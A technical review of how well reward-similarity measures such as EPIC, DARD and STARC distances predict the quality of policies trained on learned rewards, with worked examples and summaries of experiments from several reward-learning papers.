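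Learned reward A is exact for 99 positions, but it assigns a reward of 1.2 to one position outside the goal area. Its correlation with the ground truth is 0.97 and its EPIC distance is 0.12. The optimal policy for A always chooses the position with 1.2, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 1, the largest possible.

Learned reward B gives 1 to a single position inside the goal area and 0 to all the others, so it is wrong about 49 of the 50 good positions. Its correlation is 0.10 and its distance is 0.67. The optimal policy for B chooses that one position, which is good, so its regret is 0.

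The theorem covers both cases. For A, the policy puts all its probability on a position that has a hundredth of the weight, so K is 100. The root-mean-square size of the ground truth is √0.5, or 0.71. With a single choice there is no future to discount, so γ is 0, and the bound is

16 × 100 × 0.71 × 0.12 ≈ 135

The true regret is 1, so the bound holds, but it is useless because no policy in this problem can have a regret above 1. To bring the bound below 1, the distance would have to be less than 0.0009, which means a correlation above 0.999998.

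Much of the slack comes from the later steps of the proof. The average absolute difference between A and the ground truth is 1.2/100 = 0.012, so the first two steps alone give a limit of 2 × 100 × 0.012 = 2.4, which is still above the largest possible regret.

Adding positions can shrink the distance without improving the policy. With a million positions, half of them good, and the same single error, the distance falls to 0.0012 but the regret is still 1. K is now a million, so the bound rises to about 13,600. The distance averages over outcomes, so one error among many hardly affects it, but an optimal policy chooses the outcome with the highest learned reward, however rare it is.

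The error shows up in the distance if the coverage distribution gives the bad position more weight. If that position has 20% of the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the distance of A rises from 0.12 to 0.47 and K can fall from 100 to 5. The bound is then about 24, which is still too high to be useful, but the distance no longer makes A look nearly right. The Mirage reward in the previous section behaves the same way.

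In practice, training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and this changes the comparison between A and B. The table gives the expected ground-truth reward of a policy that chooses each position with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the learned reward and T is a temperature. A lower temperature brings the policy closer to the optimum for the learned reward.

| Temperature | Trained on A (distance 0.12) | Trained on B (distance 0.67) |
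|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The reward at the smaller distance trains the better policy under light optimisation but the worse one under heavy optimisation. More training on A first improves the policy and then makes it worse. B is also sparse, so its advantage depends on the agent finding the single rewarded position, a difficulty discussed in a later section.

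### Does the correlation decide everything in goal tasks?

Rocamonde and colleagues make a much stronger claim than the theorem. When the ground-truth reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, they write that the quality of the optimal policy for the CLIP reward "depends entirely on the Pearson correlation" between the two rewards. They state this without proof after their formula for the correlation, in an appendix on computing and interpreting the EPIC distance for goal tasks.

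The 100 positions satisfy the conditions of the remark, since the ground truth is 1 or 0 and all the rewards depend only on the state reached. Yet the reward with a correlation of 0.97 leads to the worst policy and the reward with a correlation of 0.10 leads to a perfect one, so the remark is false if taken literally.

The reason is that their formula compares only average rewards. For A, the average is 1 in goal states and 0.024 in the others, an excellent separation. But the optimal policy depends on the highest learned reward the agent can reach, and the average over 50 bad positions can be low even if one of them has a very high reward. A positive correlation therefore means that goal states score higher on average, but some other state may still score highest.

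In the main text, Rocamonde and colleagues make the weaker claim that the distance is a useful proxy, which in their experience correlates well with the trained policy's performance. The example doesn't contradict this, because a proxy can work for most rewards and still fail for some.

### What the STARC bounds add

Skalse and colleagues object that the EPIC bound measures regret on the wrong scale. A regret of 1 is small if policies' returns can differ by 1,000, but it is the largest possible if they can differ by only 1. We can't tell which case applies from the reward's size, ‖R‖₂, because a reward can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same return.

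For example, suppose the robot can push the package with either hand, and each push has an even chance of leaving it on a mark or short of it. Two rewards both give 1,000 for the mark and −1,000 for falling short, but one adds 1 for using the left hand and the other adds 1 for using the right. The large amounts cancel on average, so only the choice of hand affects the expected reward, and the two rewards favor opposite hands. If the four possible transitions have equal weight, the EPIC distance between the rewards is only 0.0005. A robot trained on the wrong one loses 1 on average, which is the full difference between the best and worst policies. This loss is within the EPIC bound of 16, but the small distance is misleading.

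The large amounts are a case of S′-redistribution, so STARC removes them before comparing the rewards. The remaining parts of the two rewards point in opposite directions, so the STARC distance between the rewards is at its maximum.

The upper bound for STARC covers any two policies. Suppose training replaces policy 1 with policy 2, and policy 2 earns at least as much under the learned reward. Then

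J(policy 1) − J(policy 2) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

where J is the expected ground-truth return, d the STARC distance and U a positive constant for the environment. The term in brackets is the gap between the best and the worst possible return, so the bound limits the loss as a share of what is at stake. The EPIC theorem of Gleave and colleagues compares only two optimal policies. This bound also applies to a training run that stops halfway.

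The lower bound states that, for any two rewards, there are two policies for which the learned reward favours policy 2 or is indifferent, and

J(policy 1) − J(policy 2) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d

where L is another positive constant. A large distance therefore always reflects a real disagreement about some pair of policies. EPIC has no such lower bound. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can have one for all environments at once. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same return and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem because each STARC distance belongs to one environment.

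Skalse and colleagues show that DARD has no lower bound in some environments either. In their example, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle and the agent's actions have no effect. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance, although every policy is equally good under both.

Both STARC bounds have a geometric explanation. A policy can be described by how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. Its expected return is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that transition. With these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, each reward is a direction, and the best policy is the point furthest in that direction. The worst loss from following the wrong reward grows with the angle between it and the right one, measured after removing the parts of each that can't affect the ranking of policies. A STARC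 distance is equivalent to this angle up to constant factors. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues don't expect a substantially better measure.

A small STARC distance, like a small EPIC distance, is reassuring only if one knows how large the constant is. In the problem with 100 positions, a STARC distance that uses the root-mean-square size is exactly twice the EPIC distance, so it is 0.24 for A and 1.34 for B. Since A can cause a total loss, U must be at least 4.2. With a million positions, U must be above 400.

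The lower bound describes the worst pair of policies, so it doesn't imply that B trains a bad policy. B does have a bad pair. Suppose one policy chooses a good position to which B gives 0, and another chooses a bad position 99% of the time and the position B rewards most 1% of the time. B gives the mixed policy 0.01 and the first policy 0, although the mixed policy earns only 0.01 under the ground truth and the first earns 1. Someone who trained on B and stopped at the wrong moment could end up with a policy like the mixed one. The problem disappears at the optimum of B. When Skalse and colleagues write that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret, they mean this worst case over pairs of policies, and the policy that training produces may do much better.

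They also tested how well the distances track the regret of optimal policies. They generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Technical choices had a large effect on these results. Using absolute instead of squared differences raised the correlation for STARC to 0.873, while keeping EPIC's canonicalisation but rescaling and comparing the rewards by their largest values lowered the correlation to 0.052.

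These correlations are high enough to screen rewards roughly. However, random rewards may not have the kind of error a trained model makes, such as an isolated high value in a rarely visited place.

STARC distances are harder to estimate outside small environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm that must touch a target, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the ground-truth reward and a shaped version of it. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for a random reward was 1.38, so the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. But an upper bound on regret depends on the actual value of the distance, and the error was more than half the estimate for a random reward.

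### PointMaze: distance and return in two mazes

The theorems don't establish how often a small distance goes with a good policy in practice. The early evidence comes from papers published between 2020 and 2023 that used small simulated control tasks. In every paper, the researchers knew the true reward and generated the training data from it, so they didn't have to deal with inconsistent human judgements.

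Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, the maze in which they had tested Mirage. They learned four rewards:

- Regression fitted a neural network directly to the true reward values.
- Preference learning used comparisons between clips of five steps each.
- Two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) learned from 100,000 steps of expert behaviour. AIRL trains a reward and a policy together. The reward learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy learns to collect the reward. In one version the reward depended only on the state, and in the other it also depended on the action.

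They then trained policies from scratch on each finished reward, with nine runs of a million steps, in the original maze and in a test maze. The test maze has its wall in another place, where a policy from the original maze would run straight into it. The returns below use the true reward and are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The distances are calculated from transitions in the original maze, using the mixture of random and expert actions.

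| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separates the good rewards from the bad ones, even in a maze that was not used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues also computed the distance at intermediate stages of reward learning, and it closely followed the regret of policies trained on those unfinished rewards.

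Within each group, distance is much less informative. The preference reward is twice as far from the ground truth as the regression reward, but it trained the better policy in the test maze. That policy even did better than the one trained on the ground truth, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Among the bad rewards, an increase in distance from 0.40 to 0.89 goes with only a slightly lower return. The pattern looks more like a step than a straight line, but there are too few rewards to tell where between 0.06 and 0.40 the step occurs.

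The ranking of rewards by distance also depends on the coverage distribution, the set of transitions on which they are compared. On transitions from random actions alone, Mirage's distance of 0.017 would have put it ahead of every learned reward, including the regression reward at 0.036, even though it trained policies as bad as those of the worst learned reward. Gleave and colleagues also tried a deliberately poor coverage distribution, with transitions from a point confined to a tiny square away from the goal. On those transitions, the regression reward, which trained nearly expert policies, had a larger distance (0.71) than the second AIRL reward (0.56), which failed.

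The distance is appealing because it is quick to compute. In a simpler task, 25 comparisons with a rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards took more than four hours. A check this fast can be worthwhile even if it detects only large errors.

### Large distances with good policies

In PointMaze, the misleading cases were either rewards with a small distance that trained bad policies or good rewards that happened to do badly on an artificial sample. Wulfe and colleagues found a more systematic problem in 2022. EPIC gave a large distance to learned rewards that trained excellent policies.

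Wulfe and colleagues used two tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space to a goal while avoiding moving balls. The other was a version of Reacher. They learned one reward by regression onto a shaped version of the true reward and another from preferences. They also trained another regression reward on artificial transitions, most of them physically impossible, of the kind that EPIC uses for its averages. They repeated the procedure five times. The distances in the table were computed on transitions from random actions.

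| Task and reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, ground truth | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, regression with artificial transitions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, ground truth | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.4 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
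| Reacher, regression with artificial transitions | 0.03 | 0.03 | 80.4 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward has an EPIC distance of 0.69, meaning it has almost no correlation with the ground truth. Yet policies trained on it performed better than policies trained on the ground truth, probably because the network had learned the shaped version, which is easier to learn from. The special regression reward trained equally good policies and had an EPIC distance of 0.01. The two rewards came from the same method and differed only in their training transitions, so the large distance must come from transitions that no robot can make.

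A further test supports this explanation. Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward by hand that equals the shaped reward on every possible transition and returns random noise on impossible ones. In Bouncing Balls, its EPIC distance was 0.64, and policies trained on it earned 12.2.

The effect is probably stronger in Bouncing Balls than in most applications, because Wulfe and colleagues chose to expose the problem by giving the network an input that becomes extreme when an agent jumps across the space. In Reacher the network had only the ordinary inputs, and the distance of the regression reward was much smaller. But the ranking was wrong there too. By EPIC, the preference reward was slightly closer to the ground truth than the regression reward, even though its policies earned 32.8 and the regression reward's policies earned 82.3.

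DARD ranked these two rewards correctly in both tasks, but a given difference in DARD distance did not correspond to a fixed loss of return. In Reacher, an increase in distance from 0.05 to 0.06 went with a loss of about 50 points, or 60% of the return. In Bouncing Balls, an increase from 0.03 to 0.11 went with a loss of 10%.

### Training a new policy on a finished reward

A learned reward can apparently guide the policy trained alongside it and still fail to train a new one. In PointMaze, the policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, nearly as much as an expert, while new policies trained on the finished rewards earned about −27 and −31.

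McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this failure for rewards learned from preferences in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In the usual procedure, a policy called the *sampler* produces clips, the reward function is fitted to comparisons between them, and the sampler trains on the updated reward. Researchers then often report the sampler's return. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward function, trained a new, randomly initialized policy on it, and scored this *relearner* with the true reward.

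Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, for 50 relearning runs per setting. Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners, so someone who judged the rewards by the sampler's return would have preferred the ones that produced worse relearners.

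McKinney and colleagues suggest that the data explain this result. A sampler that trains for longer soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the range from bad to good more evenly. A new policy starts with clumsy movements, and a reward learned mostly from good running gives it little information about how to improve on them. This remains a hypothesis, because they didn't vary the mix of clips independently of the sampler's training. The effect of longer training also didn't appear in their other, much smaller environment.

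That environment has two rooms connected by a narrow doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The samplers spent most of their time in the inner room, so the reward network had little data on the outer room and sometimes gave states there high values. McKinney and colleagues computed each relearner directly, without running a learning algorithm, as a policy with a temperature of 0.1, the multi-step counterpart of the policies in the table for rewards A and B. In 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

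The networks tend to make different errors in the outer room, so averaging their outputs reduces the highest false values. The samplers' returns were about the same with one network as with five, so they did not reflect the improvement. This is a realistic version of learned reward A, because a few states that the data hardly cover determine what the new policy does.

McKinney and colleagues measured returns rather than distances, so their work doesn't test EPIC directly, but it is relevant to the choice of coverage distribution. The sampler's transitions are the easiest to collect, but a distance computed on them would give little weight to the outer room, where the harmful errors were.

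### When distance predicted return

In these experiments, distance predicted return when the rewards differed greatly in quality, the coverage distribution included the places where the trained policies went, and the learned reward gave sensible values on all the transitions used to calculate the distance. PointMaze with mixed coverage met these conditions. For Mirage, the random transitions didn't include the places where the trained policies went, and in Bouncing Balls, the regression reward didn't give sensible values on all the transitions. Even with good coverage, the distance didn't reliably rank rewards that were already close to the ground truth.

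A reduction in EPIC distance from 0.9 to 0.05 is therefore good evidence of a better training reward if the coverage is broad. A reduction from 0.06 to 0.03 is weak evidence, because in the test maze, training on the reward at 0.06 produced the better policy. Researchers comparing two competent reward-learning methods usually care about these smaller differences, for which neither the theorems nor the early experiments can replace training a policy.

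## When the reward comes from language, do gains in similarity reach the policy?

Yu and colleagues treat a lower EPIC distance from the ground truth as a sign of a better reward model, and recommend using such distances to avoid policy training. For rewards from language, the evidence only partly supports this. In some experiments, a smaller distance went with a better policy. In others, the distance fell without any visible effect on the policy, or the policy improved while the distance stayed the same. Several studies trained no policy on the learned reward, so nobody knows whether their gains in similarity would lead to better policies.

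### A smaller distance and faster learning

Rewards from vision-language models are often noisy, and two nearly identical pictures can get quite different scores. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAFT, a method meant to reduce this noise without using the true reward or human labels. SAFT fine-tunes a CLIP reward while a policy is training on it, changing only 180,000 added parameters, about 0.2% of the model. It makes one correction after each batch of attempts, using one of two training losses depending on the task.

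The contrastive loss relies on symmetries. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced, and a pole that leans 15 degrees to the left is as good as one that leans 15 degrees to the right. A picture and its mirror image should therefore get the same reward, while an upside-down picture should get a different one. The loss is

L = ½ · spread(picture and its equivalents) − ½ · spread(picture and its contrasts)

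where the spread is the standard deviation of the rewards. Minimising L brings the rewards of equivalent pictures together and pushes the rewards of contrasting pictures apart. Without the contrasts, the model could reach the minimum by giving every picture the same reward.

In MountainCar, a car has to climb a hill. No two positions are equally good, so there are no symmetries to use. Koussios and colleagues apply a smoothness loss instead. They scale the rewards and the states by their averages. For each pair of moments in a stretch of an attempt, the loss divides the change in reward by the change in state and penalises any ratio other than 1. The loss is large when the reward jumps suddenly while the car hardly moves.

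They also tested the method on Reach, where a robot arm moves to a target, and ReposeCube, where a robot hand turns a cube until a given side faces up. The table gives the EPIC distances from the true reward and the corresponding correlations.

| Task | Distance before | Distance after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| MountainCar | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
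| Reach | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| ReposeCube | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The distance fell by 35% on CartPole but by only 9% on Reach, though even that smaller fall is several times larger than the variation between runs. For three of the tasks, Koussios and colleagues computed the distances on 2,000 pictures, half from a random policy and half from a policy trained on the true reward. For ReposeCube they used 10,000 random orientations of the cube. These samples are fairly broad, but the pictures include none from policies trained on the learned reward.

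Policies trained with SAFT learned faster on all four tasks. Where the original CLIP reward had led to a worse policy than the true reward, SAFT often improved final performance too. Koussios and colleagues present these results as learning curves averaged over five runs and give no table of final returns, so it is hard to say how much a given reduction in distance increased the return.

They do give one set of numbers for the benefit to the policy. They trained the same CLIP model on comparisons between pictures and counted how many it needed to match the performance of SAFT. It needed about 5,600 on CartPole, 670 on MountainCar, 13,500 on Reach and 8,800 on ReposeCube. The largest saving was on Reach, where the distance fell least. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but these numbers give no sign that a larger fall in distance brings a larger benefit. They may also overstate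 the savings. A program with access to the true reward compared successive pictures from each attempt. Such pictures look much alike, so the model might have needed fewer comparisons if the pairs had been better chosen.

Before applying SAFT, Koussios and colleagues fitted the base CLIP models to the true reward, with between 100 and 4,320 updates depending on the task. They trained policies on several versions and chose, by eye, one whose policy roughly solved the task. They wanted a reward that was good enough to refine but still had room to improve. SAFT had no access to the true reward, so the comparison between models with and without SAFT is fair. But the experiment only tests SAFT on rewards that are already fairly good.

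The learning curves also come from policies trained while the reward was still changing. McKinney and colleagues found that such policies can do well on rewards that fail to train a new policy, and the curves can't rule this out for SAFT.

### Small gains near the point of failure

Koussios and colleagues repeated the experiment with base models of different quality, which they made by fitting CLIP to the true reward for different lengths of time. With a good base model, the policy solved the task without SAFT, which only saved effort. With a very poor one, the policy failed even with SAFT. Most tasks had a range in between, which they call the critical regime, where the policy failed with the base model alone but succeeded with SAFT. An ordinary CLIP model fell into this range on CartPole. These results are averages of only two runs, except those for the ordinary CLIP model on CartPole,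 which are averages of five.

They attribute the critical regime to noise in the reward. An invented example shows why the same small correction can have such different effects. A humanoid robot should kneel, and its learned reward for kneeling is 0.30. The highest-scoring wrong pose is a crouch, and fine-tuning lowers its reward by 0.02.

| Reward for the crouch | Best policy before | Best policy after |
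|---|---|---|
| 0.35, lowered to 0.33 | Crouches | Crouches |
| 0.31, lowered to 0.29 | Crouches | Kneels |
| 0.28, lowered to 0.26 | Kneels | Kneels |

If the crouch is rare in the sample of pictures, the EPIC distance hardly changes in any of these cases. But the policy changes completely in one of them, because the correction reverses the order of the two best poses.

Rocamonde and colleagues found a similar jump when they trained a simulated humanoid to kneel using rewards from four sizes of CLIP, a vision-language model. The EPIC distance between the CLIP reward and human labels fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. But the success rate was 0% for each of the three smaller models and 100% for the largest.

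The success criterion may have made the jump look sharper. An episode counted as a success only if the robot knelt for at least half of its 100 steps, so a policy that improved from 10 steps of kneeling to 40 would still have scored 0%. This cut-off doesn't fully explain the jump, because the human rater also sorted the episodes into five groups by how long the robot knelt, and the two largest models differed starkly there too. Even these groups count only correct kneeling, so they would miss a policy that came closer to the pose without reaching it.

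Intermediate success rates do occur on this task. In a separate comparison, Rocamonde and colleagues used the same instruction throughout and found a success rate of 36% with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic ones, and 100% when they also moved the camera. The model was presumably the largest one, since no other learned to kneel. Success may therefore rise steeply but continuously between the two largest models, and four models are too few to distinguish this from a sudden jump.

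Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that the distance improves predictably with model size, but that it is hard to predict how large a model must be for training to succeed. Their evidence covers one task, with two training runs per model. If the pattern holds generally, a researcher who sees the distance fall from 0.45 to 0.40 can't tell whether the policy will change at all.

### Training a reward to minimise the distance

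Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, go further and use the EPIC distance as a training objective. Their method, REDS, starts from expert videos in which each frame is labeled with the number of the current subtask. Opening a door, for example, consists of grabbing the handle (1), pulling the door open (2) and holding it there (3). These numbers rise in steps over a successful video, and REDS treats them as the ground-truth reward.

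A neural network learns a reward from the last few frames of video and a sentence that describes the subtask, such as "a robot arm grabbing the door handle". Its training combines three losses:

- The EPIC loss is the distance between the learned reward and the staircase, which here is simply the Pearson distance between their values.
- The progress loss penalises the network if its reward doesn't rise by a small margin between earlier and later frames of an expert's video.
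- The matching loss teaches the network which sentence fits the current video, so that it can recognise the subtask when no labels are available.

Kim and colleagues then train an agent on this reward, collect its poor attempts, label them automatically, and retrain the reward network on both the expert videos and these attempts.

They measured the distance on four simulated tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for robot arms, and on One Leg, in which a real robot attaches a leg to a table. The Meta-World distances are from the reward that the benchmark's designers wrote, and the One Leg distances are from the human subtask labels. The table compares REDS with the closest of three other rewards learned from videos.

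| Task | REDS | Closest other reward | Policies trained on REDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 0.49 | 0.56 | Ahead of the other learned rewards |
| Push | 0.54 | 0.61 | Ahead of the other learned rewards and of the designers' reward |
| Peg Insert Side | 0.47 | 0.58 | Ahead; the other learned rewards did very badly |
| Sweep Into | 0.47 | 0.62 | Ahead of the other learned rewards |
| One Leg | 0.07 | 0.60 | From 1.10 to 2.45 completed subtasks |

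Within each task, the reward at the smallest distance trained the best policy. Kim and colleagues show the Meta-World success rates only as curves averaged over four runs, so the last column is approximate for those tasks. On One Leg, they first trained a policy on recorded demonstrations and then let it practise for 150 episodes. With REDS, the average number of completed subtasks rose from 1.10 to 2.45. With VIPER, a reward based on how well a video prediction model predicts the frames, it rose only to 1.25. VIPER's distance from the labels was 0.70, which means no correlation.

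On Push, REDS was further from the designers' reward than on any other Meta-World task, with a correlation of only 0.42. Yet policies trained on REDS did better than policies trained on the designers' reward itself, so closeness to that reward can't explain why REDS worked well on this task.

The very small distance on One Leg is partly due to how the comparison was set up, because REDS had learned from subtask labels of the same kind on other videos, while VIPER had never seen any. The test videos also came from a policy trained on expert demonstrations, so the distances are weak evidence of how the rewards handle bad attempts.

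Kim and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the distance by changing one loss at a time. On Door Open and Drawer Open, they kept the data and target the same but replaced the EPIC loss with ordinary regression onto the subtask numbers, and the policies became much worse. Regression also pulls the reward towards those numbers, but it penalises differences in scale and offset, which EPIC ignores. This is good evidence that EPIC distance can be a useful objective.

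Removing the progress loss also made the policies much worse. The staircase is flat within each subtask, so a perfect copy of it would give the robot no sign of progress between grabbing the handle and getting the door open. In an expert's video with three subtasks of ten steps each, a reward that rises evenly over all thirty steps would be 0.17 away from the staircase, but it would guide the robot at every step. Kim and colleagues say that minimising the EPIC distance alone can cause overfitting and fail to provide such guidance. So the best training reward in their experiments was probably not the one closest to their ground truth.

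In their second round of reward training, the network learned from the agent's poor attempts. They measured how precisely it identified the current subtask before and after this round. Precision fell from 94% to 93% on expert videos but rose from 71% to 91% on poor attempts, and the policies trained on the new reward were better. Testing only on expert videos would have suggested that the second round made the reward slightly worse.

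### When distance and policy move separately

The neutral sentence that Rocamonde and colleagues use to sharpen the CLIP reward lowered the EPIC distance for kneeling at every model size, most of all for the smaller models. They saw no matching gain in the policies. The largest model already reached 100% success on kneeling without the neutral sentence, so they tried the sentence on three poses that the robot had not fully learned: hands on hips (64% success), standing on one leg (0%) and crossed arms (0%). Using it lightly made little difference, and using it more heavily made the policies worse.

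They suggest that the neutral sentence may help small models more than large ones, or that the improvement in the reward may have been too small to affect the policy noticeably. They also say that detecting a gain might require a finer measure than the success rate. The result doesn't clearly count against the value of EPIC, because they measured the fall in distance on kneeling but looked for the gain on other poses.

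*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides stronger evidence against a close link. It studies four methods that, like Eureka, revise reward code after training. At each iteration, the researchers computed the EPIC distance between the best reward found so far and the environment's reference reward. The policies improved from one iteration to the next, but the rewards didn't get closer to the reference.

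The researchers also compared the distances with the ranking of benchmark scores within each task. The rank correlation was −0.08 on MT10, a set of ten Meta-World tasks, and +0.08 on tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. On single tasks it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4. A useful distance should have correlated clearly with the ranking, and with the same sign on most tasks.

This test may understate the value of the distance for two reasons. First, the researchers included only the best reward of each iteration, which left out most rewards that failed badly. In the PointMaze experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the distance separated good rewards from bad ones but didn't reliably rank the good ones, so a comparison among only the best rewards would miss what the distance did well. Second, the distance in this test was computed on 1,024 transitions from competent policies. Two rewards may agree on competent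 behaviour but differ greatly on the clumsy attempts a new policy has to learn from. The result still matters in practice, because a researcher choosing among several promising rewards has to make the same kind of comparison.

### Choosing the best of a fixed set

Some researchers test a learned reward by using it to rank a list of recorded trajectories, then scoring the top-ranked one with the true reward. This test is more demanding than a similarity score because the result depends on which trajectory ranks highest, but less demanding than reinforcement learning, which can produce new trajectories and so expose errors in the learned reward that no recorded trajectory reveals.

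Hwang and colleagues used both kinds of test for Masked IRL, their method for learning from demonstrations paired with instructions. In simulation they measured the *win rate*, which is pairwise accuracy on test trajectories. The main gain was that Masked IRL needed fewer demonstrations. An earlier method, which also takes the instruction as input but doesn't use it to mark irrelevant parts of the state, needed up to 4.7 times as many to reach a comparable win rate. The final result also improved, by up to 15%.

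Masked IRL also tested incomplete instructions, such as "Stay close" (no object) or "Table" (no verb). The language model recovered the intended instruction in 76% of cases. On preferences outside the training data, Masked IRL with the clarified instructions had a win rate 21% higher than the earlier method with the unclear ones.

For the test on a real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand and recorded 1,200 demonstrations for 50 preferences. Each learned reward was then used to select the highest-scoring trajectory from a fixed test set. The regret of this choice, compared with the best trajectory in the set, was 45% lower than with the earlier method when a language model marked the relevant parts of the state, and 59% lower when the marks were correct by construction. The selected behaviour was therefore better, but nobody trained a policy on these rewards, and a policy could move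 the arm in ways that don't appear in the test set.

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, learn a reward from remarks such as "move farther from the stove". A choice between two trajectories provides at most one bit of information. Here the person watches one trajectory and says how to improve it. The method works in three steps:

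1. Two networks turn trajectories and sentences into vectors. Their training makes the vector of a sentence point from a trajectory towards one that differs from it in the way the sentence describes.
2. Adding the vector of the remark to the vector of the observed trajectory gives the vector of an imagined, improved trajectory. The reward learns to prefer this to the original, under the Bradley–Terry model.
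3. The person could have commented on the speed or the height of the arm but chose the distance from the stove. The reward therefore also learns to prefer the requested improvement to the improvements that other remarks would have described.

Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary pairwise comparisons in two simulated environments, where a program with a known reward gave the feedback in place of a person. The cross-entropy between the learned and the true preferences, which is low when the two agree, fell faster with language. It also took fewer remarks than comparisons to learn a reward that picked out the best trajectory in the test set, especially in Meta-World.

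The advantage is therefore mainly speed, and the test could hardly have shown anything else. The test sets contained 45 trajectories in one environment and 32 in the other. A reward scores 1 as soon as it ranks the best trajectory first, and improving the reward further cannot raise that score. Two rewards that score 1 might still lead to different behaviour if a policy could create its own trajectories.

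In a study with a real robot arm, ten people taught the robot to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. In a survey, they rated language 24% higher on average than comparisons, and they needed 11% less time for each answer, including typing. Over 20 answers, they also gave higher ratings to the trajectories selected using the reward learned from language, and the difference was statistically significant. However, these ratings fell between the fifth and the tenth answer, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small number of participants or to more lenient ratings at the start. Again, the learned reward was only used to choose from 32 recorded trajectories.

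For both methods, the benefit depends on how much data the user can provide. A method that learns faster may give a much better reward from five demonstrations or ten remarks, but a slower one may do as well given enough data.

### Similarity without a policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report one of the largest gains in similarity. In their glucose task, a policy decides how much insulin to give a simulated diabetes patient over 5,760 steps. One of the task's two true rewards puts the patient's health first. When a language model wrote a reward function directly from a realistic specification of this goal, the function had a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) of 0.27. Their method, EARS, which learns from comparisons of imagined outcomes, produced a reward function with a TAC of 0.85 from the same specification. If there are no ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs of trajectories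 rose from 63.5% to 92.5%. The TAC values are averages of three runs, with standard errors of 0.29 for direct prompting and 0.10 for EARS, so direct prompting gave very uneven results.

The gains were smaller where direct prompting already did well. EARS raised TAC from 0.79 to 0.89 on the other glucose reward, from 0.68 to 0.74 on one of the two rewards for pandemic restrictions, and from 0.94 to 0.95 on one of the two for traffic control. On the other traffic reward, EARS did worse than direct prompting.

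Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rewards, partly because of the resources it would take. They also argue that TAC is a more complete test, because it depends on how the reward ranks all the trajectories, while a policy's performance depends only on the highest-ranked ones.

The argument about completeness is reasonable if the aim is to understand a reward. Training a policy reveals errors in the reward only in the states the policy visits, and errors elsewhere may matter when the environment changes. But training pushes the policy toward the highest-ranked trajectories, and TAC gives these no more weight than the others.

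The size of their test set shows how much this can matter. Their 500 trajectories form 124,750 pairs. Suppose a learned reward ranks all of them correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. This error reverses 499 pairs, so

TAC = 1 − 2 × 499 / 124,750 = 0.992

A policy that learned to reproduce the top-ranked trajectory would then behave as badly as the worst of the 500. With a TAC of 0.85, the 19 worst trajectories could rank above all the others. This is a worst case, like the reward with one error in 100 positions in the previous section, and real errors may be spread more evenly.

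The test set may also contain nothing like the behaviour that training on the learned reward leads to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected its trajectories at successive stages of training on the true reward, so they include bad, middling and good behaviour under that reward. Training on the learned reward might instead produce, for instance, an odd pattern of insulin doses that the learned reward scores highly.

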